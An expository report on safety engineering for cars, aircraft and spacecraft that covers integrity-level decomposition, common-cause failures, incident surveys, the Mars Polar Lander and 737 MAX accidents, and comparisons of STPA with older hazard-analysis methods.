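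The engineers then turn the AND gate in the fault tree into a list of requirements. Each lane must be able to shut the computer down without help from the other, and must calculate the flap position from its own data. The monitoring lane must use a different algorithm from the commanding lane, unless the engineers can test the calculation completely. Communication between the lanes must not let one fault disable both.

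Forsberg and colleagues kept both lanes at level A, the strictest level. Redundant hardware reduced the expected rate of random failures, but it didn't relax the rules for developing the software. They treated three similar sensors that measure an aircraft's attitude (its orientation in the air) the same way. If each sensor's hardware fails with a probability of 10⁻³, all three fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which meets the target. But a programming error could still appear in all three, so the software in each has to meet level A. SAE's guideline lets teams lower some levels if they show that functions or items are sufficiently independent in design, but the flap computers used the same type of processor in both lanes and had no separately written versions of the software.

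### Splitting an integrity level

Car engineers can lower levels more freely through ASIL decomposition. They replace one requirement with two redundant ones, each of which would satisfy the original alone, and assign them to sufficiently independent parts. One or both parts can then have a lower level than the original. A table by the software vendor No Magic lists the permitted combinations for the two strictest levels. ASIL D can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. ASIL C can become B and A, or C and QM.

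If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3, D as 4 and QM as 0, each pair adds up to the original level. This resembles the arithmetic of independent failures, where two chances of one in 100 multiply to one in 10,000 and the exponents add. For software, however, adding the levels is only a convention, because engineers have no failure rates to multiply. The numerical target for random hardware faults also does not change, so two parts developed to ASIL B must together meet the hardware target for ASIL D.

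*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists three situations in which architects turn to decomposition:

- A part is too complex to reach a high level at all.
- Reaching the level would cost too much.
- The part already exists, and its developers didn't follow ISO 26262.

For the parking brake, the team could develop the controller to ASIL B and the lock-out to ASIL A, or leave the controller's clamping function at QM and develop the lock-out to ASIL C. The second option is attractive because the lock-out is a small circuit with one function, while the controller has to handle door signals, gear positions and hill starts. Engineers call this combination of a complicated module and a simple one that checks it a monitor/actuator pair. Neither option lowers the ASIL of the switch. The lock-out doesn't block the request that a false pull at speed sends to the stability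 control, so the switch remains at ASIL C, with two contacts of its own.

If the team can't show independence, both redundant requirements take the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The company would then have to develop both the controller and the lock-out to ASIL C.

### How much independence is worth

Suppose two channels each fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour, and the system is dangerous only when both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours.

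Now suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, such as loss of a shared power supply or water in a shared connector. Those failures alone occur at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Shared causes would contribute no more than independent failures only if they accounted for at most one in 10,000 of each channel's failures.

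More reliable components reduce the risk from independent failures more than the risk from failures that share a cause. If the engineers make both channels ten times more reliable and 1 per cent of failures still share a cause, the independent risk falls by a factor of 100, but the shared risk falls only by a factor of 10. Past a certain point, the team reduces risk more by separating the channels than by improving them.

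The calculation also assumes that both channels were working at the start of the hour. If one is a backup that the system tests only every 100 hours, a fault stays hidden for 50 hours on average. The chance that the backup has already failed at any given moment is then about 0.5 per cent, and the main channel fails while the backup is not working about once in 2 million hours, 50 times as often as simple multiplication gives. This is one reason why so many of the brake requirements by Becker, Arthur and Brewer specify self-tests at start-up and at regular intervals.

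Engineers look for shared causes by analyzing dependent failures. *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, by the safety certification company exida, divides these into common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts, and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another part fail. Two parts are independent only if neither kind of failure can violate a safety goal.

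A shared cause can defeat redundant sensors even when no part is broken. If all four wheels of a car lock on ice, all four wheel-speed sensors correctly report zero while the car is still sliding. To decide whether the car has stopped, the team needs a second signal that doesn't depend on the wheels, such as one from an acceleration sensor.

Software raises a similar problem, because two teams that write separate programs for the same task may find the same part difficult. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Forsberg and colleagues cite this work and treat the benefit of writing several versions as an unproved hypothesis.

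### Keeping ordinary software away from critical software

Many parts share a computer. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) reports that a modern car's control unit has tens to hundreds of software components, and describes how integrity levels restrict which of them may run together and share memory. If an ordinary component overwrites the brake software's memory, the car has a brake fault even if the brake software itself is correct.

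The engineers must therefore show that a part with a low level, or none, can't disturb one with a higher level. For software, they usually consider three ways this could happen. A component could corrupt another's memory, use up processor time the other needs, or send it false or late messages. Memory protection prevents the corruption. Fixed time slots and a watchdog timer deal with the overuse of processor time, and checksums and message counters detect most of the faulty messages.

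People usually call this property freedom from interference, though exida points out that the standard defines the term slightly differently. Under the standard's definition, no cascading failure between the parts violates a safety goal, whatever levels the parts have. This is weaker than independence because it doesn't rule out failures with a common cause. For example, two copies of the same program on separate chips may be unable to disturb each other but still crash on the same input.

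Without such barriers, the team has to develop all the software on a computer to the strictest level that any of it needs. Suppose a control unit has 100 software components of equal size, five of which need ASIL C, and that ASIL C triples the cost of a component. With barriers, the software costs 10 per cent more than ordinary software, plus the cost of the barriers. Without them, it costs three times as much as ordinary software. The multiplier is invented, but the saving is large for any realistic value as long as only a few components are critical.

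Safety requirements in a conventional system can be concentrated in one subsystem. In the hydraulic brake analysis, almost half of the requirements (91 of 198) apply to a single control module, and eight apply to the wheel-speed sensors. Counting requirements is a crude measure, since one may take an afternoon to meet and another a year. Still, a manufacturer would want to assign its most careful engineers to the control module.

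### Where allocation goes wrong

Most published evidence on allocation mistakes comes from individual projects and experts' observations, so it doesn't show how common each mistake is. Forsberg and colleagues describe an example from an earlier safety-critical system. The engineers refined and divided the safety requirements late in the programme, and nobody validated the assumptions about the software's integrity during the preliminary assessment. This resulted in a common-mode problem, in which redundant parts could fail in the same way. Safety engineers found it only when they assessed the finished system.

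The purpose of a requirement can get lost as it passes from the aircraft level to the subsystems. The objective for the aircraft may be to prevent an erroneous function, which nobody can test directly. By the time it reaches a programmer, it may read "calculate the flap position from the lane's own data". A programmer who doesn't know the reason might sensibly save effort by letting the two lanes share a calculation, which would remove the independence the design relies on. Forsberg and colleagues therefore attach a written rationale to each requirement. They illustrate the method on the flap system but don't measure whether it prevents mistakes.

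*ATRIUM* (2020) notes that under ISO 26262, engineers must derive functional safety requirements from the safety goals while taking a preliminary architecture into account, so they need a rough design before they can write the requirements for it. AD-EYE adds that the standard doesn't specify what this rough design should look like. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) recommends splitting integrity levels as early as possible, although the standard allows it at any stage. An early split gives suppliers clear targets, but it relies on guesses about independence that may turn out to be wrong once the hardware is finished.

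Requirements can also fall outside the boundary the team drew. Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues (2021), in *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture*, give the example of a car that automatically follows another and copies its acceleration. For the follower to be safe, the leading car must not send it wrong acceleration data. An analysis of the follower alone would miss that requirement, because the part that has to fulfil it is in the leading car.

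ISO 26262 covers electronics and software but not mechanical parts. Becker, Arthur and Brewer wrote ten requirements for the mechanical parts of the brakes and called them critical to overall safety, but gave them no ASIL. For the same reason, Becker, Brewer and colleagues left the loss of mechanical steering out of their power steering study, *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*. Other engineering practices cover these parts, but the gap causes trouble when someone has to argue that the whole system is safe. Rivett (2018), in *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework*, notes that a safety requirement can end up on a mechanical part even though the argument required by ISO 26262 covers only software and electronics, and that mechanical engineers express risk and integrity differently. In the parking brake, for example, the motor electronics have an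 ASIL C rating and the caliper has none, even though a seized caliper drags on the wheel just as a false command would.

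## How does the process catch interactions nobody foresaw, and how often did it fail before autonomy?

After the requirements have been allocated and each team has built its part, engineers rely on the repair cycle to catch harmful interactions between the parts. Nobody knows how often this cycle failed before autonomy, because investigators count accidents and errors but rarely count the systems that had none. The evidence is a few surveys, some detailed accident reports and the safety record of airliners.

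### How engineers look for interactions

Integration testing is the most direct way to catch unforeseen interactions. Engineers connect two or three subsystems on a rig, then add more until they are testing the finished machine. A driver on a slippery test track would soon notice if the cruise control demanded torque while the traction control cut it.

Rare interactions are harder to catch. Suppose one occurs once in 10,000 drives. A team that runs 1,000 test drives has about a 10 per cent chance of triggering it at least once, and would need about 30,000 drives for a 95 per cent chance. A million customers who each drive twice a day would trigger it about 200 times a day.

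Common-cause analysis can reveal interactions that no test has triggered. Aircraft engineers look for shared power supplies and sensors. They also go through the aircraft zone by zone and work out what a burst tyre or a leaking pipe would damage. This can show, for example, that two systems that never exchange a signal could fail together because their cables run through the same wheel bay.

Engineers also look for features that command the same actuator, meaning a part that moves something or applies force. A simple table is enough for this. The one below is illustrative:

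| Feature | Brakes | Engine torque | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Slows the car | Holds the speed | – |
| Emergency braking | Stops the car | Cuts torque | – |
| Stability control | Brakes single wheels | Cuts torque | – |
| Hill hold | Holds the car | – | – |
| Lane keeping | – | – | Steers |
| Parking assistant | Stops the car | Moves the car | Steers |

Every column with more than one entry needs a rule for conflicting commands. For the brakes, the team might choose to apply the hardest braking requested. Cruise control then can't weaken an emergency stop, but a faulty feature that requests the most braking can override four working ones. The table also doesn't show interactions that happen outside the electronics. Lane keeping and emergency braking share no actuator here, but both depend on tyre grip, and a tyre braking as hard as it can has almost no grip left for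 steering.

When someone changes a finished design, the team does a change-impact analysis to trace the affected parts and tests and to check whether the change has made any earlier assumption false. According to the textbook chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, accidents often happen because a safe design becomes unsafe in this way, so engineers need to record their assumptions where others can find them.

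Suppose a team changes a single number in the cruise control software, raising the braking limit from 3.5 to 6 m/s². If the car brakes for no reason and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres in that time instead of 4. That may be enough to change the controllability rating from C2 to C3, which could move the safety goal and the requirements derived from it up a level.

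After release, engineers depend on incident reports. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sponsored *Learning from incidents involving E/E/PE systems*, research on how companies could learn from incidents with electronic control systems. Reports of harmless surprises can help too. If a tester reports a fault but the software turns out to be correct, the tester has misunderstood a requirement, and an operator might later make the same mistake with worse results.

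### Too many combinations to review

A team could try to review every combination of features on paper. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so the work grows much faster than the number of features. The last column assumes that one engineer takes half an hour to review each pair or triple.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 83 |
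| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 665 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 5,330 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 | 42,660 |

One engineer could finish the review in under five months for 20 features, but would need about 25 years for 80. Features also behave differently in different states. If each can be off, ready or active, every group of three features has 27 combinations of states, which makes 30,780 cases for 20 features.

Most of these combinations are harmless, and many can't occur, so engineers review the ones that look dangerous, such as features that share an actuator, a sensor or a computer. This makes the work manageable, but engineers choose what to review using the same understanding of the system that led them to overlook the interaction.

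### What the surveys found

The best-known survey of control-system accidents is HSE's *Out of control* (2003), which covers 34 incidents. The booklet describes 12 of them in detail and summarises the other 22. The trade site FMLink reported the share of incidents with each primary cause in *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The percentages correspond to the following whole numbers:

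| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of control-system failures are built in before operation begins. In these incidents, the share was closer to two-thirds (22 of 34). Later changes caused seven of the incidents, which matters for the repair cycle because every repair is also a change.

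The 44 per cent is an uncertain guide to control systems in general, although people often quote it as if it described them. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between about 29 and 61 per cent. They probably weren't random, because HSE wanted case studies showing that people could have prevented obvious defects, which favours accidents with a clear mistake in the paperwork. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, but HSE still considered its lessons valid in 2003.

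In a 1993 paper, the computer scientist Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Colyer (2017) recounts in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* that Lutz classified 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. These 209 errors were just over half of the total.

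Lutz traced each error back from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to a weakness in how people worked. In about half of the safety-related faults, the software performed a required function incorrectly. Except in faults at the interfaces between components, the main human cause was a failure to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases the requirement was missing. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within a team.

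The repair cycle worked for these 209 errors, because testing exposed them before they could do harm. But a study of the errors that testers found can't show how many they missed. This study also covers only two spacecraft, both from the same space agency.

Later work followed spacecraft into flight. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, examined 326 anomaly reports from testing the twin Mars Exploration Rovers and the 189 most critical anomalies that operators had reported on seven other spacecraft after launch. They looked for cases in which people had learned something new about the requirements:

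| What the anomaly revealed | In testing (of 326) | In flight (of 189) |
|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement, which engineers then added to the software | 35 | 11 |
| An unexpected interaction, which engineers then avoided through a procedure | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding, which engineers cleared up in the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding that led to no change | 22 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 25 |

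Twenty per cent of the test anomalies and 13 per cent of the critical in-flight anomalies involved such a discovery. Many of the missing requirements found in testing concerned timing or start-up, where software components depended on each other or on the hardware in ways nobody had written down. In flight, one spacecraft performed a manoeuvre twice because operators had loaded new software into memory that was still in use. The engineers introduced a new procedure to prevent this from happening again.

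A procedure avoids the risk of changing flight software on a spacecraft millions of kilometres away, but it works only if operators remember to follow it. Lutz and Mikulski point out that operators are more likely to forget it on a mission that lasts many years, because the people who know the reason for the procedure will leave.

Other researchers have sometimes made the in-flight results sound more dramatic. *Analysis of Safety Requirements Evolution in the Transition of Land Transportation Systems* (Damak, Jankovic and colleagues, 2018) cites the study as showing that a fourth of the highly critical anomalies led to changes in software requirements. That fraction matches the 11 missing requirements among the 44 anomalies that engineers fixed in flight software, but 11 is about 6 per cent of all 189 critical anomalies.

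Requirements are not the largest source of faults in every study. In a study of several software releases, NASA (2016) found about as many coding, interface and integration faults as requirements and design faults, or more. The two results may be compatible, since NASA counted faults of all kinds, while Lutz found that safety-related errors tended to begin with the requirements and other errors with the design. NASA also found that analysis had exposed almost half of the faults and testing 38 per cent, so a team that relied on tests alone would have had to find many more faults by testing.

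Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* is the most recent large collection, with 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90 per cent of them in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 47 incidents and produced none in only eight. This matters for the design of safeguards because a simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped but not one that sends the wrong command. Restarting the computer would have solved the problem in four cases.

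Extra code could have prevented 22 of the incidents. Prokop links these to missing requirements and unanticipated situations, but warns that the missing code is much easier to identify after an accident than before. Only ten incidents came from ordinary programming mistakes.

Prokop's teams included every incident they could find with credible documentation, which favours famous and expensive failures. The documents may also omit relevant causes. Leveson studied several spacecraft accidents and found that in some official reports, investigators blamed the software without examining how it was developed. None of these surveys gives a failure rate for the process, because none counts how many comparable systems worked.

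### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, stopped transmitting as planned before entering the atmosphere, and never resumed contact. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a review board concluded that the descent engines had probably shut down too early. The board had little doubt about this cause, but it couldn't exclude others because the lander sent no data during its descent.

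The lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs to detect the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The board reconstructed the likely sequence as follows:

1. About 1,500 metres up, the legs swing out, and the jolt makes at least one sensor give a brief false signal.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two "touchdown" readings in a row, it stores the information that this leg has touched the ground.
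3. The false signal ends, but the software doesn't clear the stored information.
4. At 40 metres, the radar triggers the software to start acting on touchdown signals. The software first checks for a sensor that is stuck on. The sensor now reads correctly, so it passes.
5. The software finds a healthy sensor and a stored touchdown, and shuts down the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second at that point. It would then have fallen the last 40 metres in Martian gravity and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 80 km/h.

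In tests, the false signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two readings in a row, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes does. After the loss, engineers twice deployed the three legs of a similar lander in a cold vacuum chamber. Each time, at least one leg gave a signal longer than 20 milliseconds, enough to produce two readings in a row.

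The sensors, legs and software all met their own specifications, but the software specification was incomplete. The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited the software from using touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. Engineers left that rule out when they copied the neighbouring requirements into the detailed software specification. Even the original wording didn't mention false signals from the legs, so a programmer could not have known why the rule existed.

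The omission became dangerous because of a sensible decision to start reading the sensors long before landing. Sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on earlier missions, so engineers required the early start to keep the load constant. If the software had started reading the sensors at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended. The failure therefore needed the leg movement, the early readings and the stored result together, and a review that checked interactions only in pairs could have missed it.

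The project had several chances to find the problem:

- A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line without discussing them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend.
- In June 1998, technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running, but an error in a wiring drawing had left the sensors wrongly connected. They corrected the wiring and pushed the footpads by hand to check it, but they didn't repeat the deployment.
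- Testers simulated a sensor that was permanently on. The software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers confidence, but nobody tried a signal that came and went.
- Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree that included a false touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing reassured them.

Engineers found the fault after the loss, while testing a lander for the 2001 mission. Someone pressed the touchdown simulation button too early and released it, and the engines later shut down unexpectedly. Engineers fixed the fault with one line of code that cleared the stored result.

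Tracing every spacecraft requirement to the software specification would have exposed the gap, and repeating the 1998 test might have too, so the accident doesn't show that the interaction was impossible to foresee. The tight budget probably also contributed. JPL had asked the team to land on Mars for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission, and JPL's managers could see almost none of the contractor's work.

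The investigation uncovered another fault. If the lander's main receiver had failed during the descent, the software would not have switched to the backup as intended, because it first waited for a command through the failed receiver. The tests had always sent such a command, so they did not reveal the fault. Without the crash, it might have remained unknown until someone needed the backup.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

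The repair cycle itself failed on the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acts when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had responded to a single faulty sensor in each crash.

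Boeing rated the risk of an unwanted MCAS activation on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond in time. Assuming this makes the worst effect of a failure seem less severe, so overestimating pilots also leads to looser requirements on the equipment.

Boeing then gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. It had designed the function for tight turns at high speed and later modified it to act at low speed as well, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned the review from a panel of its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel's chair wrote that MCAS had evolved from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive", and asked whether poor communication had kept people from examining the consequences.

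A good change-impact analysis would have revisited the original rating and tested whether pilots could still cope. But the panel found that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", Reuters reported. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, and Boeing employees who carried out certification work came under "undue pressures".

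The rules for modified aircraft contributed too. The MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Under these rules, a manufacturer doesn't have to reassess areas that a change doesn't affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked for separate changes. But the rule didn't require them to analyse every interaction at the level of the whole aircraft, and it dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes.

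The original MCAS design relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and a reset let it issue repeated commands, so pilots who corrected the first nose-down movement could face another. Both features made the pilots' task harder than a simple assessment would suggest, and the FAA (2021) listed both as safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

The faulty sensor could also set off several alarms at once. The panel questioned whether certification gave enough weight to multiple alarms and the shock of an unexpected emergency. The pilots were, in effect, the backup channel for MCAS, and one fault could both trigger the hazard and make the backup less reliable. Engineers would call this a common cause if both channels were electronic.

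Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with an unwanted stabiliser movement. This left the design unchanged and again relied on the pilots' response. The second crash came four months after the order, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft.

The panel found that methods for assessing system integration and human factors were available when the 737 MAX was certified, but that Boeing and the FAA applied some of them only partly and others not at all. As with the Mars lander, the organisations involved could have found the problem with existing methods. That makes it hard to accept that the 737 MAX belongs among the nine incidents that Prokop says people could not have foreseen with reasonable effort.

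### The record in the process's favour

Accident reports describe the process's failures, but the process also produced very safe machines. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, the five-year worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years.

The worldwide rate of fatal crashes can be roughly compared with aviation's objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. If an average flight lasts two hours, the worldwide rate is one fatal crash per 5 to 6 million hours from all causes, including weather, pilots' mistakes and poor maintenance. Airliners as a whole therefore met the objective if their systems caused fewer than about half of the crashes.

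The panel credited certification with a major role in this record. It did not estimate how large that role was, and most of its members came from the authorities that certify aircraft. Better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance also prevent crashes. Nobody can compare the crash rates of certified and uncertified airliners, because regulators don't let airlines carry passengers in uncertified aircraft. The closest available comparison, between the F-4 and F-14 fighters, is inconclusive.

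The repair cycle also has unusually good conditions at airlines. They fly thousands of similar aircraft for decades, so a fault found on one can lead to a correction on all the others. A planetary lander may be the only one of its design, and it lands only once. Part of the airliner safety record thus comes from learning after release, sometimes from accidents, and a new design has no such experience behind it when it first carries passengers.

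The pilots' contribution to safety is even harder to isolate. Crash statistics leave out failures that a crew noticed and handled before anyone got hurt, including harmful interactions the engineers had missed. They measure the aircraft and its pilots together, so they can't show how safe the aircraft would have been without a crew.

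## Can a different hazard analysis find harmful interactions earlier?

Engineers can probably find some harmful interactions earlier if they analyse how the parts of a system control each other, as well as how each part might break. The best-known method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has been developing since 2004. In the few direct comparisons, people using STPA found hazards that people using other methods missed, but an independent study found that the reverse also happens.

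### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers usually handle complexity by splitting a system into parts, studying each part and combining the results. This works for an aircraft's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, list what must be true for it to work in general:

- Each part operates independently.
- A part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system.
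- Parts do not affect each other through feedback loops or other indirect routes.
- Engineers can examine interactions in pairs and then combine the results.

Older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems with a lot of software often don't. Leveson therefore treats safety as an emergent property of the whole system.

The handbook describes several accidents and mishaps in which nothing broke. In a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The developers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy missile's way, so the software fired a live one. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars parked on moving ferries,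 and the whole ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

An engineer who asks how each part could fail will not find these cases, because the antenna and the anti-theft device both worked. But older methods can include such interactions. HAZOP starts from deviations, which don't have to be failures, and the experts who reviewed the Mars Polar Lander included a false touchdown signal in their fault tree. The argument for STPA is stronger if it is limited to the claim that older methods give engineers less help in thinking of interactions.

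### The four steps, with two controllers and one brake

Leveson's approach treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something has to keep the system within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. The example below is illustrative and borrows one feature from a collision avoidance system analysed in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). In that system, a driver who brakes during an automatic emergency stop switches the automatic system off for that emergency.

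The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, in this case death and injury. It then lists the hazards, which must be states of the whole car:

- H1: The car does not keep a safe distance from what is ahead.
- H2: The car slows abruptly although the road ahead is clear.

"Brake failure" doesn't belong on this list, because it is a possible cause of H1, and naming one cause so early could keep the team from looking for others. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from what is ahead".

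In the second step, the team draws the control structure. Each controller appears above whatever it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller has a process model, which is its picture of the situation. For a human controller, this is what the person believes about the situation.

| Controller | Command | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Press the brake pedal | View of the road, warning sound, feel of the car slowing | Is the car stopping in time? |
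| Emergency braking computer | Brake at full force | Radar, camera, wheel speed, on/off switch on the pedal | Is a collision near? Has the driver taken over? |

The table already exposes a gap. The computer receives a signal when the driver presses the pedal, but no information about how hard.

Next, the team goes through every command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the computer's command to brake:

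| Possibility | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not brake when a collision is near and the driver is not braking (H1) |
| Given wrongly | The computer brakes at full force when the road ahead is clear (H2) |
| Wrong timing | The computer starts braking too late to stop before the obstacle (H1) |
| Wrong duration | The computer stops braking while a collision is still near (H1) |

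As in a HARA, each entry has to state the context. The four possibilities resemble HAZOP's guide words, but the team applies them to the commands of every controller, including the driver.

The last step is to find scenarios that explain each unsafe control action. For the bottom row, suppose the driver hears the warning and touches the pedal lightly. The switch closes, and the computer withdraws its command because its rule is that a driver who brakes has taken over. The driver has just felt the car braking hard, believes the car is handling the emergency, and doesn't press harder in time.

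At 50 km/h, full braking at 9 m/s² would stop the car in 10.7 metres, short of an obstacle 12 metres away. But if the computer stops braking after half a second and the driver's light braking then slows the car at only 2 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 29 km/h, even though every part has worked as specified. A rule that the brakes must apply the hardest braking requested wouldn't help, because the computer is no longer requesting any.

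The team can now write a requirement that the computer keep braking until the danger has passed or the driver is braking at least as hard. To meet it, the car needs a sensor that measures pedal pressure, which is much cheaper to add during design than after the car is built.

Leveson and Thomas work through a similar case, an airliner whose crew and automatic controller can both command the wheel brakes. On a wet runway, the wheels may slide without turning fast enough to show that the aircraft has landed. The controller's process model then still treats the aircraft as airborne, so the controller doesn't brake. The team must also look for ways correct commands could go wrong before they reach the brakes. For instance, an actuator might receive conflicting commands from two controllers and follow the wrong one.

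### What the comparisons found

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, antilock brakes, or the equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours to find software safety requirements.

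| Mean result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

Dividing the number of requirements by the time taken shows that STPA produced requirements about 10 per cent faster than FMEA and 45 per cent faster than fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call STPA the least efficient method because it took the longest in total.

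The shares in the first row add up to 100 per cent, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or, more likely, the researchers added up the three lists without removing duplicates. The row therefore compares the lengths of the lists and can't show how many requirements only STPA revealed. It also counts trivial and vital requirements equally. The difference in length was statistically significant, but it comes from nine group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis.

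Sulaman and colleagues looked at the overlap. One of them had already analysed the collision avoidance system with STPA, and another then analysed it with FMEA without seeing the earlier results. The STPA analyst listed 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst 21, in roughly the same time by their own estimate. After they had matched the lists, 30 distinct hazards remained. According to their matching table, both analysts found 11, only the STPA analyst found another 11, and only the FMEA analyst found 8. (A diagram in the same paper gives 13 shared hazards and 9 found only with STPA, apparently because the FMEA analyst had split two of the shared hazards in two.)

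Their percentages imply that five of the 30 hazards involved interactions between components. The STPA analyst found all five and the FMEA analyst found three. This fits Leveson's argument, but a difference of two hazards is tiny and could be due to the analysts as much as the methods. Only the FMEA analyst found the failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which received a risk score of 80 out of 125. No hazard scored higher.

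Other comparisons favour STPA more clearly. Sulaman and colleagues summarise one on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, where STPA identified every cause in the fault trees and others in software and system design. In another, on a procedure for changing altitude over oceans, analysts found 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had helped develop STPA took part in the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

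Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations, STPA found everything the traditional methods did and more, at much lower cost. The eight hazards that only the FMEA analyst found do not fit that claim. The evidence on cost is also mixed. The students took longer with STPA, and Sulaman's analysts took about the same time with both methods. However, *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) cites a study of a four-wheel-drive powertrain in which STPA was much faster than the alternatives.

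These comparisons barely address whether STPA reveals harmful interactions earlier. A team can start STPA with one controller, one command and one controlled process, long before there is a detailed design. But none of the comparisons followed projects from the first concept to the test track to see whether those that used STPA had fewer late surprises. In one well-known case, the discoveries came late. According to lecture slides by Kim, two people spent three months applying STPA to a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analyses. They found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months.

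### Objections and replies

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, which makes it hard to decide where to focus. It is a worst-case method, so the team must list an unsafe command even when a backup would probably prevent the harm. Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities make sense only for events with a statistical pattern, which software errors and human decisions lack. They suggest ranking the results by the potential losses. Car engineers could also rate the hazards for severity, exposure and controllability as before, since an ASIL doesn't depend on how often a part fails.

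The claim that the analysis is complete is harder to defend. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this shows only that no kind is missing. The team may still leave out a controller or fail to think of a dangerous context. The control structure also usually omits physical effects such as a spreading fire or a leaking pipe, so engineers still need to check what these could damage.

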